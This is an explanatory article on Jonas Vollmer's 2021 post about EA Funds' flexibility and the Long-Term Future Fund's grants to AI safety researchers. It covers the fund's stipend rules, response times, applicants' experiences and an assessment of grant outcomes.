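# Jonas Vollmer's 2021 post "EA Funds is more flexible than you might think" and the fund's record

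## What did the post say?

Jonas Vollmer's *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think* is a short post published on 5 March 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Vollmer ran EA Funds, which pools donations and grants the money through several separate funds. The post lists seven things EA Funds could do that he thought applicants might not expect. For applicants who hoped to work on AI safety without an employer, the most important of these funds was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which ran from 2017 until it closed in August 2026.

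EA Funds was a small operation in early 2021. Legally it belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the non-profit that runs the forum, but since December 2020 it had made its own decisions and reported to CEA's board. Max Dalton and Vollmer (2020), in *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA*, put its staff at two full-time posts and its grants for the year at $6.9 million. The LTFF had just received a record 114 applications, against a previous high of 91, though they thought the number of good ones was growing more slowly, if at all. (EA Funds became part of CEA again in mid-2025, as its new director recounted in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026).)

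EA Funds had four funds. The LTFF paid for work to reduce global catastrophic risks, including those from AI and from engineered or natural pandemics. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), until recently the EA Meta Fund, supported projects that bring people, money and knowledge into effective altruism. The Animal Welfare Fund supported work to improve animal welfare. The Global Health and Development Fund, managed by staff of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took no applications, so the post did not apply to it. At each of the other three, a committee of fund managers decided on applications, and until that spring the managers were unpaid volunteers. In *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, Vollmer and Sam Deere (2021) announced the new committees on 23 March. The permanent members of the LTFF committee were Asya Bergal (chair), Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka. Vollmer and Deere described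 the funds as short of both managers' time and strong applications.

CEA hired Vollmer in July 2020, and by March 2021 his title was Executive Director of EA Funds. He had studied medicine and economics and run the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI safety research non-profit. He later helped set up the Atlas Fellowship, a talent programme for students, and was chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project when it published the scenario *AI 2027*.

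Vollmer published the post two days before applications closed on 7 March. He had opened the funding round on 13 February with *Apply to EA Funds now* (2021), and he reminded readers of the deadline at the top and bottom of the new post. The post reads best as an attempt to attract better applicants. It contains little firm policy, since most of its verbs are "can" and "will consider".

### The seven claims

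Vollmer first discussed how long funding could last. EA Funds usually decided on one grant at a time, and its managers changed over time, but it could consider committing to fund someone for longer. Failing that, it could tell grantees how easy or hard it expected further funding to be. That is a fairly weak assurance, because the new managers served two-year terms and had little control over their successors' decisions. When Vollmer and Deere set out plans for each fund later that month, they listed long-term funding relationships as an aim of the EAIF. For the LTFF, they instead described "active grantmaking", in which managers start projects rather than wait for applications.

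Vollmer was more enthusiastic about academia. The LTFF and EAIF had received few requests for scholarships and "would be very excited" to fund more. They could also pay for teaching buy-outs, which release an academic from teaching to do research. He saw the lack of requests as the obstacle, and few graduate students and postdocs seemed to know about buy-outs. His one caveat was that a buy-out is only sometimes a good idea.

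Vollmer wrote, more tentatively, that EA Funds would also consider organisations, including medium-sized ones. The LTFF and EAIF had not decided whether they wanted to fund larger organisations in the long run. Until they did, they would consider any organisation for which they had no "comparative disadvantage", meaning any that another funder was not plainly better placed to support. As a practical test, EA Funds would, "at least for now", consider any organisation that Open Philanthropy had not seriously considered. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest funder in the area.

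EA Funds had made some grants above $250,000 and would consider more, though it might refer such a case to another funder along with its own evaluation. Grants of that size were bound to be rare, since twenty-eight of them would have cost more than EA Funds gave out in all of 2020. Vollmer thought EA Funds was most useful in evaluating grants that other funders had not heard of or had no time for, and those are mostly small.

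The post's boldest claim is about how quickly the funds could act. The LTFF and EAIF ran funding rounds because a round takes less effort per application, but they could decide at any time of year. If a project needed money within a month and the next decision date was three months off, Vollmer wrote, the funds could "still make it happen". If a project would have a very large impact if funded within three days, and none otherwise, there was "a high chance" that they would get it funded. The three-day case is a thought experiment in which speed is worth almost any trouble. It shows that no rule prevented such a fast grant, but not how long an ordinary application would take, and Vollmer made no promise about that.

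The LTFF and EAIF could also make anonymised grants, leaving personal details out of the public reports that explained their decisions. The terms Vollmer had set out in the February call were tighter than the post suggests. If an applicant asked for an anonymised report, the fund would consider it but might offer only a choice between a public grant and no grant. If an applicant wanted no report at all, the fund would refer a good enough application to private donors instead of funding it from EA Funds.

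Lastly, Vollmer wrote that EA Funds was open to passing along applications for which it was the wrong funder, either because it lacked the money or because the applicant was a for-profit start-up. He said he was in touch with Open Philanthropy and investors sympathetic to effective altruism, among others, and that they wanted to see interesting applications. Referral, too, depended on a manager thinking the fit was good. One application could therefore reach several funders, and Vollmer had estimated in February that the form took less than a few hours to fill in.

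### The working hypothesis

Vollmer generalized from the list, writing that EA Funds would listen to arguments and would not stick rigidly to its own rules. He said it had few constraints and was good at finding ways around them, "except for some legal ones". He told readers unsure whether EA Funds could fund something that "the best working hypothesis is that it can".

The word "can" matters because the rule covers only eligibility. A fund can be willing to read any proposal and still reject most of them, so the rule doesn't indicate an applicant's odds. It is still a sensible guide to whether to apply. Someone who wrongly assumes they are ineligible may lose the project without the fund ever hearing of it, whereas an ineligible application wastes only a few hours. Vollmer had already told readers of the February call to "err on the side of applying".

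The legal exception is the only firm limit in the post. Vollmer did not specify which grants it covered, although the February call had named two kinds that the law would probably rule out.

### What the post left out

Vollmer's post did not mention upskilling or career transitions, or offer to pay people during them. The only individuals he mentioned by occupation were graduate students and postdocs. He did not write about independent researchers, and the text of the post did not mention salaries.

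Vollmer discussed salaries in a comment he added about four hours after the post, labelled "further, less important thoughts". He argued that novel projects often should not get long-term funding, because nobody yet knows whether they will achieve much. But he also wanted the people working on them to feel financially secure, which usually means funding them for a long time. To provide that security through pay instead, he suggested that applicants ask for "generous salaries for a short time frame" and then think hard about stopping early if the project was not producing results.

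Vollmer gave no figures, but suppose a researcher can live on $4,000 a month and a fund is willing to risk $48,000. Spread over a year, the money just covers living costs. A researcher who sees by the fifth month that the idea isn't working has a strong reason to carry on, since stopping means losing the money they live on. If the fund instead paid $8,000 a month for six months, it would spend the same amount but learn half a year sooner whether to continue the project. The researcher would have up to $24,000, before tax, to live on while looking for something else. The drawback is that researchers whose projects go well would have to apply again after six months and wait for an answer. The scheme also depends on fund managers being willing to accept the higher monthly rate.

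The advice matches what Vollmer had written on 16 February in a comment under the February call, after someone emailed him to ask how much to request. He suggested estimating how long it would take to test the project's key hypotheses and get some early results, then adding one to three months of slack. He thought this would usually come to between 2 and 12 months, for one to four full-time salaries plus expenses. Good results would support a second application. Without them, the team might well want to stop, and he expected this would be mainly because they had better uses for their time, more than because another grant would be hard to get. He also told the applicant not to bother looking for outside money at that stage. He explained that EA Funds had not made grants for several full-time posts at once because it had not received any high-quality applications of that kind.

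In his comment of 5 March, Vollmer also worried that some people who had repeatedly failed to get funding, and were vocal about it, were discouraging others. He argued that a refusal was usually specific to the project and the person, and that the same person might get funding for something else. He also expected funding in effective altruism to be "excellent in the years to come", extrapolating from recent growth in the number of careful funders with a long-term outlook. Under the same post, Michelle Hutchinson, soon to be named a manager of the EAIF, suggested publishing a one-page write-up of the problem, the proposed solution and the team as an easier first step than asking funders for a call.

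### Where the missing offers were

In the February call, three weeks before the post, Vollmer listed "up-skilling in a field to prepare for future work" among the things the LTFF had historically funded. The list also included scholarships, buy-outs, money to make existing researchers more effective, seed money for new organisations, movement-building, and direct work in AI, biosecurity and forecasting. A second list, of grants that all the funds could probably make to individuals, included self-study, research projects, workshops and creating content or tools. Vollmer also reminded readers that the minimum grant had dropped from $10,000 to $1,000. For someone who wanted funding for a month or two of reading, the lower minimum probably mattered more than anything in the March post, because such a request would previously have been too small.

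Vollmer mentioned career exploration in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (2021), posted in June when the LTFF and EAIF switched to rolling applications. He listed it alongside student scholarships, local groups, entrepreneurial projects and top-up funding for poorly paid academics, and said grants could range from $1,000 to $500,000, or more in some cases. In the same paragraph he linked to the March post and repeated its title as a reminder, which may be part of why the two posts are easy to confuse.

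The most generous offer came from Evan Hubinger, who had joined the LTFF as a guest manager in the spring and was a regular one by June. In *You can talk to EA Funds before applying*, posted on 28 September 2021, he wrote that many grants he would like to make never reached the fund, because people found it intimidating or did not realise that it would pay for their idea. So he invited anyone who could use money to help the long-term future, and who was not already planning to apply for a grant anywhere, to send him a private message. Hutchinson and Michael Aird made the same offer for the EAIF, and Kieran Greig made it for the Animal Welfare Fund.

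Hubinger gave four examples of requests that often excited him and that he rarely saw. They use the word "longtermist", which describes work meant to improve the far future:

- a person wants to move into a longtermist career and needs some financial reserves to make the change easier;
- a person already in a longtermist job would get more done with money to spend on saving time;
- a person has a project in mind but wants to be free to drop it for a different one during the grant;
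- a person has an ambitious idea that would cost more than the LTFF's grants usually came to.

The request for reserves is the career-transition grant that the March post lacks. The request for freedom to switch projects goes further than anything Vollmer had offered. It also seems to conflict with the February call, in which Vollmer had said the funds would have to confirm one specific project before paying. Hubinger did not explain how to reconcile the two. Two days later, he commented that EA Funds could fund "essentially anyone", including people with a separate job, people without a degree and school pupils who were excited about effective altruism.

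## What did the Long-Term Future Fund pay for?

The Long-Term Future Fund made 25 grants in the funding round that Vollmer advertised in March 2021. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists these and two grants that the managers had made outside the round, for a total of 27 grants worth $1,650,795. The largest grant was $250,000, the smallest $2,491 and the median $42,000. The fund expected to get up to $220,000 back.

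The list is evidence of what the fund would support. Applications closed two days after the post appeared, so we can learn almost nothing from the list about whether the post led anyone to apply. The list also omits applicants the managers rejected.

### Scholarships and teaching

Vollmer had written that the LTFF would be very excited to fund more scholarships. The largest grant of the round gave Amon Elders $250,000 for a PhD in computer science with a focus on AI safety. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant, was more wary of funding PhDs than Vollmer had been. He worried about adverse selection, because governments, universities and supervisors already pay for most good doctoral students, so those who apply to a small fund have disproportionately been rejected by other funders. Elders was an exception because he was not a UK citizen and, after Brexit, was ineligible for most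 of the usual funding. He had five offers, including from Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College.

Other academics in the round gave similar reasons for needing the money. Toby Bonvoisin got $18,000 for the first seven months of an Oxford doctorate on modelling viral pandemics, because his offer had come too late for other funding. David Krueger got $200,000 for students and computing at his new AI safety lab in Cambridge. His job offer there had come after many of the deadlines for student funding. The fund seems to have been keenest to give scholarships to people who could show why they couldn't get money from the usual sources.

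Buy-outs from teaching were rarer. David Reber, a PhD student at Columbia, received $20,000 in late 2021 to outsource tasks, read up on AI safety and find mentors, but the fund declined to also buy him out of teaching. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained in *December 2021* that the managers thought teaching was probably of some value to him at that stage, and that they were not yet sure enough about his research. In October 2022 the LTFF paid Daniel Herrmann $64,000 to free him from teaching during a PhD on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Both decisions fit Vollmer's caveat about buy-outs.

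### Organisations and large grants

The Legal Priorities Project, a young organisation doing academic legal research on the long-term future, received $135,000 in the spring round to hire two researchers and an operations manager. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, doubted that academic arguments often change policy. He backed the project anyway because he thought a new organisation might turn out very well, while a failure would waste only a modest amount of money and effort. Rethink Priorities, a more established research organisation, got $70,000, a quarter of the budget it had asked for. Asya Bergal guessed that this was the LTFF's fair share, given the other funders available.

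The LTFF also helped to set up the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which became well known in AI policy, as a non-profit outside the University of Oxford. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues described a grant of $177,000 for this. The application was for $257,000, to cover legal and other expenses, salaries for the first two hires, and three months' salary for Markus Anderljung while he set up the organisation. Another funder paid the remaining $80,000. In April 2022 the LTFF gave GovAI a further $401,537 for salaries and overheads.

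No grant in the spring round exceeded $250,000, so the 2022 GovAI grant better supports what Vollmer wrote about large grants. The LTFF also paid $305,000 in late 2021 for the PIBBSS Fellowship, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI alignment, and $316,000 in June 2022 for SERI MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Grants of this size went mostly to organisations and programmes. The LTFF paid $200,000 of the $572,000 budget for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, and another donor covered the rest.

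### Speed, privacy and referrals

In its May 2021 report, the Long-Term Future Fund listed a $6,917 grant made outside the round to Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The grant paid for a research assistant on a project about the lessons of COVID-19. It shows that the fund's managers would act between rounds. The fund called the grant timely but did not report when the two had applied, so it is unclear how quickly the managers acted.

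Two grants in the round were anonymous, one of $33,000 for research on how AI systems learn from human preferences and one of $41,869 for a PhD student. The write-up of the student's grant left out the name but gave the university, supervisor and main publications, so colleagues could probably have worked out who it was. By the time of the July 2021 report, Bergal and colleagues had made public write-ups optional, a looser policy than in the February call.

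Many grantees took up the option. In their report on the eleven months to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues counted 25 grantees who had asked for anonymised reports and 13 who had asked for no report at all. Linchuan Zhang, the main author, had become slightly less keen on anonymous grants by then because he suspected that some people just found it annoying to be funded publicly.

The fund also referred two applications worth $120,000 to private funders in the spring of 2021, and two more worth $110,000 later that year. One of the later two was from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who wanted $50,000 for six months of open-ended work. The other was from Peter Hartree, who had spent several years at the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wanted $60,000 for six months of independent study and a few projects. The managers liked both applications but doubted that all of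 the work qualified for charitable funding. Referral could therefore get such work funded if a private donor was willing.

### Funding the same person for years

Vollmer had offered to consider longer funding relationships, but most people whom the LTFF supported for years received a series of short grants. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $160,000 in total. The January 2022 grant was for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, and the September grant was for work on shard theory, which concerns how rewards during training shape what a system comes to value.

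Smith and several collaborators then published a paper on sparse autoencoders. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. If the method works, a person can tell what each item stands for. Smith's team found many items in language models that people could interpret. The LTFF had also funded the paper's first author, Hoagy Cunningham.

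People disagree about the value of this work. Zhang, who did not claim expertise in the field, thought that research on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. When Zhang circulated a draft saying so, a senior figure in technical AI safety objected strongly. Anthropic had published similar work around the same time, and the critic thought only Anthropic's evidence was strong enough to persuade other researchers to build on the method. Zhang found this argument plausible but not overwhelming.

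The objection matters because, if Anthropic's paper would have had the same effect on its own, the LTFF's grants achieved less than they appear to have. But the managers could not have known in 2022 that a large company would publish on the same idea in the same months. Even if the critic is right about the paper, the grants look good as a bet on a person.

Other repeat grants grew as the managers saw results. Wentworth received $35,000 in the spring 2021 round and $180,000 for a year in September 2022. Alexander Turner received $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, and in April 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a year. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the 2023 grant, disagreed with most of Turner's research directions. He still counted the grants to Turner among the best the LTFF had made in recent years, because Turner kept getting more insight from those directions than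 Habryka had expected.

The fund did not renew grants automatically. When Joe Collman received a third grant in July 2021, $35,000 for AI alignment research, Gleave wrote that he would put more weight on concrete output next time.

The LTFF gave many stipends for six months or a year and only occasionally committed for longer at the outset. In April 2023 it granted Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, paid the other half. Kosoy was developing a mathematical theory of learning agents that would be safe to build. Habryka had read little of the technical work and relied mainly on other people's good opinion of it. John Burden received $209,501 in October 2022 for two years of research on the risks of large AI models.

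### Paying people to learn or change career

The round advertised in the March post paid for a career change, a use the post did not mention. Adam Shimi, who had finished a PhD on the theory of distributed computing in 2020, received $60,000 for a year of independent research to help him move into AI alignment. Gleave, who set a high bar for research of this kind, was reassured that Shimi had research experience, was being mentored by Evan Hubinger for about an hour a week, and was looking for a permanent job. The fund gave Shimi another $17,355 later in 2021, when he was short of money.

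Two grants from July 2021 were less like ordinary research funding. Aryeh Englander, who worked on AI at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, received $100,000 to replace the income he would lose by going half-time to do a PhD. Hubinger called the case "quite marginal", but the laboratory would not let Englander lead an AI safety project without a doctorate. Andrei Alexandru, a software engineer, received $27,645 to pay the fees for a master's in machine learning at Cambridge. Hubinger favoured most requests like Alexandru's, where someone who shared the fund's aims wanted to gain a skill or credential in machine learning.

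The LTFF had paid for upskilling as early as 2019, when Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study AI techniques before a PhD. Such grants became common in 2022. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund made more than thirty grants for upskilling, self-study or a change of career. These are some of them, with the monthly rate worked out from the total:

| Recipient | Date | Purpose | Months | Amount | Per month |
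|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amrita A. Nair | July 2022 | Learn technical AI safety and test fit | 3 | $1,000 | $333 |
| Samuel Nellessen | July 2022 | Study machine learning alone | 6 | $4,524 | $754 |
| Brian Porter | September 2022 | Move from academic philosophy to alignment | 12 | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| Dan Valentine | September 2022 | Move into technical alignment research | 12 | $25,000 | $2,083 |
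| Chu Chen | November 2022 | Learn technical alignment research | 12 | $96,000 | $8,000 |
| Simon Möller | November 2022 | Move into technical AI safety through a curriculum and a project | 6 | $65,000 | $10,833 |
| Peter Ruschhaupt | January 2023 | Explore careers in AI governance | 3 | $20,000 | $6,667 |
| Rusheb Shah | March 2023 | Learn technical AI safety | 6 | $50,000 | $8,333 |

The highest monthly rate is more than thirty times the lowest. Some of these people may have worked part-time or needed money only for expenses, so the rates are a poor measure of how much the fund valued each person's time.

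Some grants from the same period were stranger. The LTFF paid $15,000 for a science fiction or fantasy novel based on the effective altruism community. It paid $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off, and $3,000 to store a copy of an alignment research collection in an Arctic archive for five years. It paid someone $27,000 retroactively for managing two rounds of SERI MATS. Ardysatrio Haroen got $745 to take part in a course on machine learning safety, less than the $1,000 minimum that Vollmer had announced. These grants could encourage an applicant with an odd idea more than anything in the spring 2021 round.

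### How the fund set stipends

The managers had no pay scale, but for new and unproven grantees they commonly aimed for about 70% of what the person could earn in industry. The manager handling the application first estimated the industry salary for similar work where the grantee would be working, and compared 70% of that figure with the request. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount, taking into account factors such as the applicant's track record. The chair of the LTFF and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the size of the grant.

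Suppose a software engineer could earn $150,000 a year. Seventy per cent of that is $105,000, or $52,500 for six months. The managers would probably grant a request for $50,000 in full and reduce one for $80,000. They might well leave a request for $25,000 unchanged, because they were readier to cut a high request than to raise a low one. This may explain some of the spread in the table. It also made Vollmer's advice to ask for a generous salary over a short period quite valuable, since people who asked for little were likely to get little. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked for a stipend of $71,000 for a year, which Zhang and colleagues noted was well below what he could have earned elsewhere. The fund paid it, along with about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses.

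Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, wanted people to be able to move to useful work without a huge sacrifice, but he also wanted to save money and deter grifters. Habryka described the rule as a compromise between stipends so low that able people would go into industry and stipends so high that they would attract people who expected little supervision and thought they could get by without much visible progress.

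The discount was effectively larger than 30% for anyone who had to cover an employer's usual costs. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to pay for things like health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that estimate, a $105,000 grant with nothing added for these costs is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500, or 50% to 58% of the engineer's industry pay.

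The fund departed most from the rule for applicants who could earn very high or very low salaries. A guest manager said that someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than 70% of it, while someone who could earn $50,000 might reasonably get all of it or more. The fund also considered the cost of living, whether the applicant had a family and the quality of the research. Grantees whose first grant succeeded still did not usually get full market pay. One donor asked why the fund compared its grantees with people in industry when so many of them were doing academic work. The answer was that universities offer prestige and tenure as well as a salary, while the LTFF could offer only money.

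### The price of an extra hour

Gleave used a different calculation for people who already had an income. The anonymous PhD student in the spring 2021 round lived on a £15,000 annual stipend (about $21,000 at the time) and wanted money for things like office equipment, meal replacements and a cleaner. Gleave guessed that an extra $20,000 a year would let a student in this position do 2 to 8 more hours of productive work a week. The grant comes to $400 a week over a 50-week working year, so each extra hour costs $50 to $200.

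Gleave then put a value on an hour of the median junior AI safety researcher's time. He would be very excited to pay $50 for it, would weakly favour paying $100, and would lean against paying $200, though he wasn't sure. At $100 an hour, the student had to gain about four hours a week for the grant to be worth making. Nobody had measured how many hours people save with quicker meals and a cleaner, and Gleave said his valuation could be four times higher or lower depending on the person, so the estimate is most useful for showing that the decision depended on the hours saved and the value of each hour.

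Gleave was willing to pay slightly more for the time of people already in the field than for newcomers' time. He preferred ten researchers who each produced 1.1 units of work to eleven who each produced one, because researchers in a larger field spend more time communicating and because a field's reputation depends partly on its average member. His main worry about this student was the topic. He thought there was about a 25% chance that the student would not turn to more relevant work within three years, and said he would regret the grant if so. In July 2021 he applied the same reasoning to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, one of Krueger's PhD students, who received $85,530 to make his research more productive.

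### The record as a whole

When EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure in August 2026, it said the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was therefore a little under $43,000, almost the same as the median grant in the spring 2021 round.

EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which covers all of its funds, listed 1,591 grants in April 2026. These were dated from 2017 to 2025, so the database did not yet include any from the LTFF's last year. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has an undated entry for a $45,000 grant to Yuxiao Li for independent research on interpreting AI systems (a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for computing). The fund was aimed mainly at individuals to the end. In 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* still described the LTFF as a source of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals, independent researchers and new projects,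 but warned that the money might be late.

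## What happened to people who applied?

Before June 2021, people who wanted money from the LTFF had to fit their plans around three funding rounds a year. On 17 June, three months after his post on flexibility, Vollmer announced that people could apply to the LTFF and the EAIF at any time. The funds would aim to decide most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42, and might answer urgent ones within a few days. Josh Jacobson, who had received LTFF money himself, welcomed the change. He knew of people who would have applied but found no round open and moved on to work they thought less valuable.

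Grantees also had to wait for the money, which Vollmer said typically arrived three and a half weeks after the decision. Due diligence took about a week, and EA Funds then paid grants in monthly batches. An applicant who got a yes on day 21 would therefore have the money about a month and a half after applying. EA Funds could cut the payment time to a few days in urgent cases. People who expected a gap could also apply early. Hubinger was comfortable funding a project 6 to 12 months ahead, though Vollmer said the funds would usually prefer to wait unless the applicant had a good reason, such as the long lead times in academia.

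### How long the answers took

The fund missed its first target, which was to decide most applications within 21 days. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. Asya Bergal put the mean over the fund's whole history at 54 days in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), which she wrote as she prepared to step down as chair.

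The two figures cover different periods, but the gap probably comes mostly from a few very long waits. Suppose ten people apply and wait 10, 15, 20, 25, 28, 30, 35, 40, 60 and 277 days. The median is 29 days and the mean is 54. Without the last person, the mean would also be about 29. Bergal called the mean "very unstable" for this reason, and apologised to applicants for setting false expectations about the fund's speed and reliability.

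Even the median probably understates the wait for a serious application, because it presumably includes applications rejected after a brief look. Esben Kran asked the managers for the response times of accepted applications alone, which would have been more useful to someone planning to live on a grant.

### Accounts from applicants

AI Safety Support, a non-profit that helped people get into AI safety research, ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the LTFF. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, was burnt out by then and no longer wanted to be in charge the next time it needed funding, even if the LTFF approved the full grant. A few days after announcing this, Hepburn learned that the LTFF had not given a decision because it was short of money, and that it would already have rejected the application if the project had fallen below its normal funding bar.

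The silence had also hurt Hepburn's chances with another donor, who could have paid for a whole year but had hesitated a few weeks earlier, mainly because the LTFF had not decided. The donor assumed that the managers had doubts about the project and that the fund had plenty of money. Hepburn could have corrected both assumptions with one sentence from the LTFF. He asked the fund for better communication more than for faster decisions.

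Other applicants had the same trouble getting information. In the summer of 2023 the LTFF put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its bar. Someone who had applied at the end of April commented on the forum copy of the fund's report, *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply and did not know whether the hold affected them. A manager apologised for missing the emails and said an explanation should have just arrived. In early 2024, another person, commenting on a complaint about the EAIF, described a four-month wait for the LTFF, with unanswered emails and unrealistic times on the website. They said they knew a couple of others with similar problems.

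EA Funds answered that complaint with figures for all of its funds together. Among people who had applied in the previous 90 days, the median time to a decision was 20 days and the mean was 25. Nobody who applied in that period can have waited four months, so the figures leave out the cases people were complaining about and aren't good evidence of the big improvement on 2023 that they appear to show. A commenter pointed this out and suggested counting only applications at least three months old, and reporting percentiles and the share still unanswered. EA Funds replied that it had tried counting open and closed applications separately and that this changed the figures by no more than 10 days, but those counts also leave out the older applications.

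EA Funds also cited its anonymous feedback form, where applicants rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5 on average. People who had given up on a reply were presumably less likely to fill in the form, but a score that high still makes it unlikely that most applicants had a bad experience. EA Funds attributed the problems to a few very slow cases that made the general experience much worse.

### Was the LTFF slower than other funders?

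EA Funds was probably not slow compared with other funders. Abraham Rowe, who had done a lot of fundraising from traditional non-profit funders, defended its speed in the comments under Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. He guessed that a funder that answers in two months is faster than 80% of foundations and other institutional funders, and that one that answers in one month is faster than at least 95%. He estimated that the usual wait was three to six months. He also thought that EA Funds was on average the fastest of the main funders in effective altruism.

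Rowe was replying to a thread that Ryan Carey started by calling the fund's malfunctioning "severe". Carey's main complaint was that the fund broke its promises. The website still told applicants they would hear within eight weeks, and typically within four. He had also heard that people sometimes had to send several emails, weeks after a deadline had passed, to find out what was happening.

Rowe's comparison doesn't really answer this. A researcher who expects to wait four months can save up or stay in a job until the decision comes, but one who expects to wait four weeks may already have given notice. An established charity usually has other income while it waits to hear from a foundation, whereas an independent researcher may have only savings.

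The managers disagreed about whether Carey's criticism was fair. Zhang thought it was, and said he had often felt, as a fund manager, that he did not have things together at a basic level. Parikh thought it was unfair because he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and two other funders. Both agreed that the fund should have given applicants more accurate expectations. Bergal had already changed the application form to warn people with urgent requests that the fund might miss their deadline and to encourage them to apply elsewhere too.

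In December 2024 the LTFF went back to rounds as a trial. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, Zhang, Parikh and Habryka (2024) set a deadline of 15 February, promised answers by 31 March and expected to pay most of the money by 30 April. Someone who applied on the last day would wait at most 44 days for a decision, and someone who applied on the day of the announcement up to 101. Applicants knew the date in advance, which was one of the managers' reasons for the change. When someone asked about the next round under *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (2025), Parikh said he was not sure when it would be, but probably in the next quarter.

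Some applicants were still waiting when the fund closed in August 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. With applicants' permission, they also passed applications to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new funding platform, and they promised everyone an answer either way. EA Funds was more careful about promises in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), where it called quick and reliable answers a top priority for the LTFF's successor but declined to give a number of days until it was confident it could meet it.

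### Who got a grant

Applicants' chances were better than the complaints might suggest. Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or half of those that weren't desk-rejected. That implies the managers rejected about 25% after a brief look and another 37% or so after a fuller assessment.

Applicants' odds had improved since 2020, the year before Vollmer's post. By Bergal's count, the fund made 34 grants from 211 applications that year (16%) and 263 from 878 in the year to March 2023 (30%). The second rate is lower than 37.4%, probably because it includes applications that people had withdrawn or the fund had not yet decided. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, commented that managers with little time relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of an applicant, so people they already knew of were much more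 likely to get money. A promising applicant from outside effective altruism whom the managers didn't know of probably had worse odds than average.

A rejection could end someone's work in the field. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, which predates Vollmer's post, an independent researcher wrote that nine months of funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had run out by January 2020. The LTFF and one other fund then rejected the researcher's applications. The researcher, who had settled on a budget of $5,000 a month, knew of no other promising source of money and no alignment organisation that would hire a remote worker.

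Jay Bailey had a much better experience. He had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, including a year and a half at Amazon. He had a computer science degree from a university that he said ranked around 1,000th, and little background in mathematics or machine learning. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, he described using LTFF money to study the mathematics of machine learning, reinforcement learning and transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Five months after receiving the grant, he had a place on SERI MATS to do two months of full-time research under Owain Evans.

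Bailey thought he probably would not have got the place if he had been unable to change his plan halfway through the grant. This is some evidence for the freedom to switch projects that Hubinger offered in September 2021. A year later, Bailey wrote *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, which concentrated on his mistakes. He wanted people whose own plans had gone wrong to compare themselves with him and see that they were probably still all right. His rule was to leave the field if he could not get a job in it and failed twice to get funding.

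### How the grants turned out

The best public attempt to judge the results is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere looked at grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so that every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, and compared what he found with the grant's purpose. If a grantee had changed plans, he accepted something of similar value. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

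| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, though he added that it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. That share would stay at 48% if the six grants about which he found very little all failed, and rise to 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up some of these grants he found work that was unpublished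 or hard to locate.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, because a harsh or mistaken one could hurt a private person. Robert Miles received $39,000 for his videos, which had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected. Its organiser said the money kept the centre going until 2020, after which it supported itself.

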